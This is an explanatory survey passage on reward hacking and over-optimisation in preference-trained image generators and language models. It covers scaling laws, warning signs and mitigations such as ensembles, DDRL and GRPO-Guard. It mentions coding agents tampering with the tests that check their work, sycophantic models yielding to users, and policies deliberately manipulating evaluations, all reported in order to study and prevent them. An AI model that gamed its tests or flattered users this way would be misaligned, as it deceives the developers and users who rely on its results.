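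4. *Check for unwanted content.* More questions covered things the prompt ruled out, such as a background. These counted only for the roughly 3,100 prompts that a classifier labelled strict. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so extra details there cost nothing.
5. *Normalise.* For each of the three scores, the researchers subtracted the batch average and divided by the standard deviation, so that no score dominated because of its scale. They then added the scores with equal weights.
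6. *Veto known exploits.* If a detector found a known exploit in an image, any positive preference score became zero.
7. *Update the generator.* DiffusionNFT compared 24 images for each prompt. An image one standard deviation above its group's average received a weight of 0.6, which moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards that image.

The researchers chose the exploits for step 6 after a first round of training without vetoes. They examined 205 of the resulting model's failures and found two recurring faults: garbled text nobody had requested, and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. For the second fault, the detector compared the image with one from the original model, because style drift is hard to judge from a single image.

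Suppose an image has normalised scores of 1.5 for preference, −0.5 for requested content and 0.2 for unwanted content. Its total is 1.2, but if it contains garbled text, the veto lowers the total to −0.3. An image without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check. The model trained with the veto beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detector's output as a fourth score.

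Finally, they averaged the adapters from the runs with and without vetoes. A full run generated about 170,000 images on 32 GPUs.

### What 69 Elo points mean

Arena's users see two pictures from unnamed models and vote for one. The leaderboard converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1202.1, a gain of 69 points. A gap of d points implies that the higher-rated model wins with probability

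1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 60% for 69 points. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, and 69 Elo points correspond to a score difference of about 0.40. The ratings have margins of 14 and 13 points, so the win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 62%. Users would therefore still choose the original model's picture about four times in ten.

Ideogram 4, another open model, was trained with the same recipe, but without vetoes or averaging and with an added reward for rendering text correctly. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which made it the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026. The gain implies a win rate of only 53% over the original model and is not much larger than its margin of error.

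These are blind votes from real users, which are better evidence than most studies of image generators offer. But Arena also supplied the training votes and the prompts, so the models were trained on the preferences of the same population that later judged them. The result may not hold for people who use image generators for other purposes.

### Optimising the preference score alone

To find out what each part contributed, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with different rewards and had two language models compare each trained version with the original on 1,000 prompts. The figures are for the Arena scorer and use the checkpoint that Gemini selected as the best of five from each run.

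| Reward | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with unwanted content on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

When the model was trained on the preference score alone, the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. They stayed at least as attractive as the original model's but left out more and more of what the prompt asked for. Training on PickScore caused the same loss of content. A single score lets gains in beauty offset missing objects, and beauty seems easier to improve. When Ideogram 4 was trained on only the preference score and the text-rendering reward, it won 26.6%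 of comparisons.

Training the scorer on more votes raised the win rate, but with diminishing returns. Without vetoes, the full recipe reached a win rate of 53.7% with a scorer trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Adding the check for requested content to the full-size scorer improved the win rate by more than the last 4.9 million votes did.

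The evidence that the veto helps is weaker. The run with vetoes did no better overall than the run without them, and the benefit appeared only after averaging. Part of that benefit came from averaging itself, since combining two checkpoints from the veto run already gave 64.4%. Each result also comes from a single run.

The choice of rewards mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Ban and colleagues also used DiffusionNFT with its developers' published mixture of rewards, which included PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original model.

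### Real photographs as the preferred images

Chen and colleagues see a problem in the preference data. Nearly all the pairs consist of generated images, so the winner may have distorted details or unnatural colours and still be better than the loser. The label marks the better image without giving the generator an example of a good one, and a reward model trained on such pairs has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO raised preference scores but made images more uniform in style.

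Their alternative starts from professional photographs in the HPDv3 dataset. Software finds the most noticeable part of each photograph, and an old, weak generator redraws that part, usually damaging it. The original is the preferred image and the redrawn copy is the rejected one. The generator being trained first learns to produce output closer to the photographs in general, and is then trained on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO.

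With only 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.04, practically the same as Diffusion-DPO with 851,000 pairs, and scored higher on HPSv3 (7.33 against 6.80). Participants in an 18-person study preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained this way to the models it was compared with. However, the method still relied partly on human labels, because the researchers selected the 512 photographs using PickScore, which was trained on people's choices. The HPSv3 score may also be inflated, since HPSv3's training data included photographs from the same dataset.

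Chen and colleagues also applied the same procedure to popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai. The resulting model beat the one trained on photographs on all six automatic measures, with a PickScore of 21.57 and an HPSv3 score of 8.67. These images were also ones that people had liked, so the quality of the preferred examples probably matters more than whether they are photographs.

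The first stage of training, which moves the generator towards good examples, also matters. When the researchers skipped it and applied Diffusion-DPO directly to the 512 photographic pairs, PickScore reached only 20.74 and HPSv3 only 6.11, both lower than with 851,000 ordinary pairs. Most of the apparent advantage over ordinary preference data on these two scores therefore came from the first stage, which the Diffusion-DPO baseline lacked.

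## Reward hacking: how it arises and how to recognise it

When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while the images showed less and less of the content described in the prompts. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the proxy reward by exploiting its errors while true quality stagnates or falls. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train past the point where true quality peaks. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

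### How an accurate reward model can make a policy worse

Suppose a reference model can write only three replies to a prompt, A, B and C. The reward model ranks A and B correctly but badly overrates C, a poor reply that the reference model rarely writes. The last two columns give the ideal policy under a strong and a weak KL penalty. As before, this policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

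| Reply | True quality | Proxy score | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 49% | 68% | 31% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 49% | 25% | 0.6% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2% | 7.5% | 69% |

The next table shows how this affects the averages. The last column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different replies drawn from each policy.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Reward model's accuracy |
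|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.61 | 0.74 | 92% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 71% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.56 | under 1% |

With the strong penalty, training helps, mostly by replacing B with A. With the weak penalty, the proxy score rises much further, but the policy ends up worse than the reference model. C's score is 0.2 higher than A's, so the formula multiplies the odds of C over A by exp(0.2/β), which is 2.7 for the strong penalty (β = 0.2) and 55 for the weak one (β = 0.05). The reference model writes A about 25 times as often as C, so C becomes more common than A only under the weak penalty.

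Good average accuracy doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the average depends on how often each reply occurs. If a reply makes up 2% of the reference model's output, overrating it lowers the reward model's accuracy by only eight points, however large the error. Training then makes that reply common. Testing on more pairs from the reference model would only confirm the 92% accuracy. A real language model has vastly more than three possible replies, so training has many more chances to reach one that the reward model overrates.

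In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a general version of the argument, treating the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature has a weight of 10% and is either present or absent. Its presence multiplies a reply's odds by 1.6 when β is 0.2, by 7.4 when β is 0.05 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. The factor for true quality also grows as β falls, but among replies of similar quality, the irrelevant feature determines which one the policy writes.

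### Measuring the rise and fall

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study had traced a rough curve of this kind with human labellers, but measuring its shape precisely takes far more labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score throughout.

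The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gain R in gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves, and b is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

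Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gain then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. Reaching 4 nats takes about 150 samples by the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, while 16 samples reach only 1.84 nats. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With constants like these, drawing too many samples would lose some quality but would hardly ever give a worse result than drawing one.

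Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples and then found that it still held for as many as 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help at all.

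Policy size had little effect on reward hacking in the two policies compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score surprisingly still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy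 from passing the point where the gold score peaks, but it can't raise that peak.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. A limit of 10 nats may therefore restrict one method more than another.

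One example from the experiment illustrates over-optimisation. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge". From 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above "A sponge". The gold model therefore makes errors too, and the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, excluding any further gap between those labels and what people want.

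### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.75 points of true quality on average. True quality then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

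Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model can learn to keep raising the score as length increases, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that people judged. Reply C in the example above is similar because it was too rare for the comparisons to correct its score. The Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model also reached high predicted rewards through behaviour that nobody had judged.

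Correlations within the training data can also be misleading. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

A policy could also manipulate the evaluation deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later cases in which coding agents tampered with the tests meant to check their work.

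### How much drift the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but found no clean formula for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one from a simple model in which the quality of possible replies is normally distributed.

The best of n random replies is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing it costs a little less than log n nats, so a policy with a budget of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K replies. The labels set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and nobody can reliably pick out anything better than the best of those. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

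√(min(log M, K))

The safe KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons allow for only about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, while a larger one lets the policy drift further than the labels can guide it.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

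This is good evidence that extra labels bring steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for any particular KL budget, because the researchers fitted the height of the peak and not its position. They also selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They ran each method with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

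For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With weak regularisation towards the reference model, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model, and its win rate fell almost immediately. IPO was the least affected. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

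In DPO, the cause is somewhat different from that in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new outputs and the reward model scores some of them wrongly. DPO can shift probability to outputs outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible replies and two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. A policy minimises the loss if it splits its probability evenly between A and B, but also if it puts all of it on the third reply, which nobody has judged.

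The usual training statistics don't reveal reward hacking. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs by probability predicted the quality of its summaries. A developer who waits for the loss to stop falling will probably train for too long.

### Growing answers

The most common sign of reward hacking in text is growing length, as with NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter reward model. People often rate longer answers higher because they look thorough, and a reward model can learn this preference more easily than it can learn to recognise a complete answer. The policy then pads its answers with repetition, headings or empty phrases. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, one study traced a large part of the apparent gains from standard preference training to length alone. The survey also describes reasoning models that produce repetitive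 self-corrections, which look like careful thought but add nothing.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant of GRPO that takes length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary, since the variant's gains were similar to or larger than those of ordinary GRPO.

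Freezing the reward during training worsens the growth in answer length. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared two training runs that started from the same model, and both rewards included length. With a frozen reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the researchers kept refitting the reward during training, it grew only from 553 to 648, and the resulting policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the frozen-reward policy.

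Answers that keep getting longer after their quality has stopped improving are a warning sign of reward hacking. A long answer is not enough evidence by itself, because some questions need more detail. Weaker models seem more prone to this kind of hacking. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, length accounted for much more of the change in a response's probability in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so length is only one of the features that training can exploit.

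### Images with faults that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues studied how different rewards fail in image generation. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPSv2, which predicts human preference
- an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear
- an alignment scorer, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
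- HPSv2 and the detector together

During training, they also tracked several scorers that were not part of the reward. Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. Training on the detector or the alignment scorer lowered the scores for human preference, beauty and technical quality. Training on HPSv2 raised the beauty score but lowered both measures of whether the image matched the prompt, and its results collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. PickScore and two other general scorers did not improve consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

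The pictures showed the same tendencies. HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and its usual over-saturated colours, even when combined with the detector. The detector and the alignment scorer produced plain scenes with the object in the middle, which are easy to check but less varied and less realistic.

All four rewards also led to distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. HPSv2 did little better than chance on the 202 pairs of faulty and faultless images, which helps to explain these distortions. The table adds the results for other scorers, again counting a tie as half.

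| Scorer | Faultless image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and the alignment scorer mostly gave both images the same score, because a warped racket is still recognisable as a racket. The aesthetic predictor more often scored the faulty image higher. Adding more rewards of these kinds wouldn't solve the problem, since none of them reliably penalises a distorted object.

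The last row is ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy, which needed only about 200 example images. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic faults. The researchers refined the question without retraining that model. They started with a one-line version, had a language model study the mistakes it led to and propose better wordings, and kept the ones that worked best. An optimised version includes instructions to look at lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberately surreal elements.

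They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. Each cell shows the rating without ArtifactReward and then with it.

| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
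| Object detector | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Alignment scorer | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Realism improved in every case. It improved most with HPSv2, which had made the pictures less realistic than the original model's when used alone. Beauty fell in three of the four cases, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. On a second benchmark, the changes were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

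With the 1-billion-parameter version, however, GPT-4o rated the images higher on all three qualities after training with any of the four rewards, even without ArtifactReward. A weak generator probably has so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps. In the detector run, GPT-4o's beauty rating rose while the automatic beauty scores fell, so a falling score on one measure doesn't prove that the images got worse. All the judges in this comparison were models, so it is uncertain how much of the gain people would notice.

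### What to watch during a run

A rising reward shows only that optimisation is working, so to recognise reward hacking, developers need measurements that the policy isn't trained on. Most of the warning signs below come from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The reward holds steady or rises while KL divergence grows and a separate judge's score falls | Over-optimisation, often with repetitive or meaningless text |
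| Median length keeps growing while correctness levels off | Padding |
| The number of tokens per correct answer rises | Padding, even if the answers are still right |
| The reward for correct format reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero | The policy has learned an empty template, or the checker can't read its answers |

According to the guide, repetition usually appears between steps 50 and 150 and excess length between steps 100 and 200. The timing will vary with the model and settings, but these ranges are a reason to check early and often.

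KL divergence isn't enough on its own because it measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the change is good. A policy can adopt a flattering tone without moving far. Wang and colleagues' survey describes two more specific checks. In one, testers change either the formatting or the meaning of the policy's outputs and score them again. If the formatting changes affect the reward more, recent gains may be superficial. The other uses the policy's last layer, where the overall size of the values tends to drop sharply when the policy starts to ignore the prompt and fall back on a template. This second check adds little computation.

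A separate judge used to detect reward hacking should measure different qualities from the reward model. In Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run, the aesthetic predictor's score rose along with the reward because both favour colourful images, so a developer who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong. The judge also stops being useful if developers add its score to the reward, because the policy then learns to raise that score too.

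Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a gold score throughout. Ordinary runs have no such score, but developers can save the policy at regular intervals and have people who don't see the reward compare its outputs with the starting model's. If people's ratings fall while the reward rises, the developers can go back to the last version saved before the decline.

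## Measures against reward hacking and what they achieve

Going back to an earlier version of the policy undoes the damage from reward hacking, but gives up whatever further training could have added. Researchers have therefore tried to delay this damage by collecting new labels, making the reward model harder to exploit, restraining the training algorithm, or replacing the score with a different kind of reward.

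### New labels in every round

In Atari games, reward hacking persisted only when labelling had stopped. With language models, developers can likewise keep labelling by collecting a new batch of human judgements after each round of training. The new labels then cover the outputs that became common in the last round, including those the old reward model scored too highly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, with new labels for 1,000 prompts in each. The reward models became harder to exploit, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, although fitting the reward model takes longer each round. Restarting each round from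 the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from over-optimisation in that round.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels and measured the results, so the labels could correct every fault that the measure counted. Human judges overlook some faults, which further rounds won't correct. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

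### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble of reward models needs no new labels, and disagreement between the models is a sign that an output is unfamiliar. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer at 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and a strange one at 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4. The strange answer has the higher average (1.0 against 0.85), so a policy trained on the average would still learn to write it. Training on the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores, favours the ordinary answer.

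*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' simulated setting, where a large reward model stands in for human judges. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvement from ensembles there as limited, but consider it promising to combine them with cautious rules, such as penalising disagreement between the models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of another 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Reward models trained on the same labels tend to share errors. If every model in an ensemble overrates padding, they agree about a padded answer and the penalty stays small.

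Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report how much reward hacking remains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in three settings prone to reward hacking. In the first, users dispute a correct answer, and a sycophantic model gives in. In the second, the reward model favours long answers. In the third, the model can cheat on the tests that check its code.

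| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Average length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |

The ensemble undid about half of the rise in sycophancy but less than a third of the rise in cheating, and it lowered helpfulness by 12 points. Beigi and colleagues included these runs as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them. All the figures come from automatic measures. When GPT-4o compared answers overall in the sycophancy setting, it preferred the plain PPO policy to the original model in 62.3% of cases, and the ensemble's policy to the original model in 64.1%. These rates hardly reflect the 18-point difference in sycophancy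 between the two policies.

Running several copies of a large reward model takes a lot of compute, so *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses two small existing scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to check the reward used to train an image generator. It calculates an image's uncertainty as its rank in the batch under the training reward minus its average rank under the two scorers. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores, gets an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. *GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about a tenth of each batch, and leaves the policy free to move towards the others. It also updates the reference model from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back a policy that has improved.

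He and colleagues report, based on automatic scores, that this is enough to prevent reward hacking. However, the check can only catch faults that the two extra scorers penalise. In Hong and colleagues' test with distorted objects, the aesthetic predictor preferred the faulty image more than half the time, so the check might miss a duplicated limb.

### A reward model with fewer features to exploit

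A policy can exploit answer length only if the reward model's score depends on it. The weighted sum in an ordinary reward model's last layer covers thousands of internal numbers, which leaves room for many accidental correlations. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this layer. Their model first converts the numbers into the strengths of a set of factors, θ, and then computes

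r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … 

where Φ holds the weight of each factor, which is the same for all answers. Neither strengths nor weights can be negative. The model treats both as uncertain quantities with a probability distribution, and training pushes most of them towards zero unless the human judgements support a larger value. A factor that predicts preferences only by accident should then lose its influence.

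In a test on pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.123 for the new model. The new model also runs as a single network, so it needs much less compute than an ensemble.

Duan and colleagues then used a version of the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of comparisons and the original's in 22%. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two experts chose the trained model in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%. But both tests compared the trained model with the model before training, not with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. The human test is therefore evidence that training helped, but it provides little evidence about whether the new reward model reduces reward hacking. For that claim, they rely on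 best-of-n sampling with another reward model as the standard.

Some measures improve the reward model, as NVIDIA did with a larger one that reduced padding. Other measures add a detector for known faults, as ArtifactReward and the Arena veto do.

### Early stopping and KL limits

Early stopping requires only the checks needed to find the right moment. A KL penalty may have much the same effect, if Gao and colleagues' finding that it only stops the policy sooner on the same curve holds. The table above is consistent with this, since the penalty reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness. In image generation, the penalty can lower the score only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists a PickScore of 22.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 23.41 after Flow-GRPO training without a penalty and 23.31 with one.

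In diffusion models, however, the penalty can fail even when the KL divergence looks safe. Training computes the divergence on the policy's half-finished images, and the reference model's predictions become unreliable once these images no longer resemble its training data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained a video generator with a penalty ten times as strong as in their main experiments. The KL divergence levelled off halfway through training, but later versions of the policy still produced videos full of noise textures.

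### Anchoring diffusion training to data

Ye and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with ordinary diffusion training. Their method, DDRL, uses a stored set of good examples. While reinforcement learning makes high-scoring videos more probable, the network is also trained to predict the noise added to these examples, and its predictions get worse if it drifts too far from them. In theory, the best policy has the same form as with a KL penalty, except that the distribution of the stored data replaces the reference model. When no suitable data exist, developers can use the original model's outputs.

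The researchers trained two sizes of NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5 with two different rewards. Fifteen researchers then cast about 9,600 votes comparing videos side by side, without knowing which method had produced each one. They favoured DDRL over the original model and over both Flow-GRPO and a similar method, DanceGRPO, in all eight settings. The reported margins are doubtful because the paper's worked example gives 40% wins and 18% losses as a 32-point lead, when the difference is 22 points.

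DDRL's advantage could come partly from weaker optimisation. DanceGRPO reached higher rewards in most settings, and a policy has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward when it raises that reward less. In one video experiment in *FewStepRL* (2026), for example, the larger reward gain came with the larger decline on measures outside the reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same reward level.

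DDRL's image experiment comes close to such a comparison. Models trained to render text reached 82.3% accuracy with DDRL and roughly 84.5% with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Voters nevertheless preferred DDRL's images by 22 points over Flow-GRPO's and by 53 over DanceGRPO's, which had tended to become simple pictures with large captions in the middle.

DDRL doesn't need a reference model in memory during training, and one version requires hardly more computation than training without any penalty. The error in predicting noise on the stored data also serves as a warning sign. When it rose by more than 10%, most of the policy's outputs showed reward hacking.

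The same experiments show that early stopping is a crude measure. After 256 training iterations, the models trained with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO were both worse than the original model, so the researchers stopped every method at 128 iterations for the main comparison. For the larger generator, they also had to lower the learning rate. DDRL, however, could continue to 256 iterations without voters liking its videos less.

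### Repairing the clipping in flow models

The clipping in PPO and GRPO limits the ratio between a step's new and old probability, which should average about 1. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in flow models it averages less. If a step adds noise of size s, then

log ratio = −‖Δ‖²/(2s²) − Δ·ε/s

where Δ is the old prediction minus the new one and ε is the random noise drawn at that step. The last term averages zero, but the first is always negative. The ratio therefore rarely reaches the upper limit, which should stop the policy from overdoing whatever led to a high score. In the researchers' measurements it never did, while the lower limit mostly took effect at the final step.

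GRPO-Guard adds back the missing ‖Δ‖²/(2s²) and multiplies the result by s. This leaves −Δ·ε, which has an average of zero, and the noise level no longer determines how often clipping occurs. The method also evens out update sizes, which had differed between steps by a factor of about 20.

To measure side effects, the researchers averaged the scores of three image scorers, scaled so that the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 1.00. Training with Flow-GRPO to render text gave 94% accuracy but lowered the average to 0.88, while GRPO-Guard gave 93% and 0.99. With GenEval as the reward, the average was 0.84 for Flow-GRPO and 0.89 for GRPO-Guard, so most of the damage remained. People also preferred GRPO-Guard's images in a separate test with 100 image pairs for these tasks.

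Scores alone would not have revealed some of the reward hacking. After training on PickScore, Flow-GRPO's average score was 1.16, well above the original model's, but its images showed nearly identical faces and distorted bodies. GRPO-Guard adds almost no computation, but its developers note that it can't correct the reward model's errors.

The sampler can also contribute to reward hacking. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the noise that Flow-GRPO adds for exploration can leave grain in the images, and reward models may score this grain as fine texture. Coefficients-preserving sampling removes the excess noise.

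### Win rates instead of scores

GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Four nearly identical images with scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.806 therefore get the same advantages (−1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60) as four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The images' standard deviation is only 0.0019, so a lead of 0.003 over the average trains the policy as strongly as a lead of 3, even if it comes from slightly brighter colours.

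Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. When they trained FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, which gives especially similar scores within a group, the reward kept rising but the images collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the scorer, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

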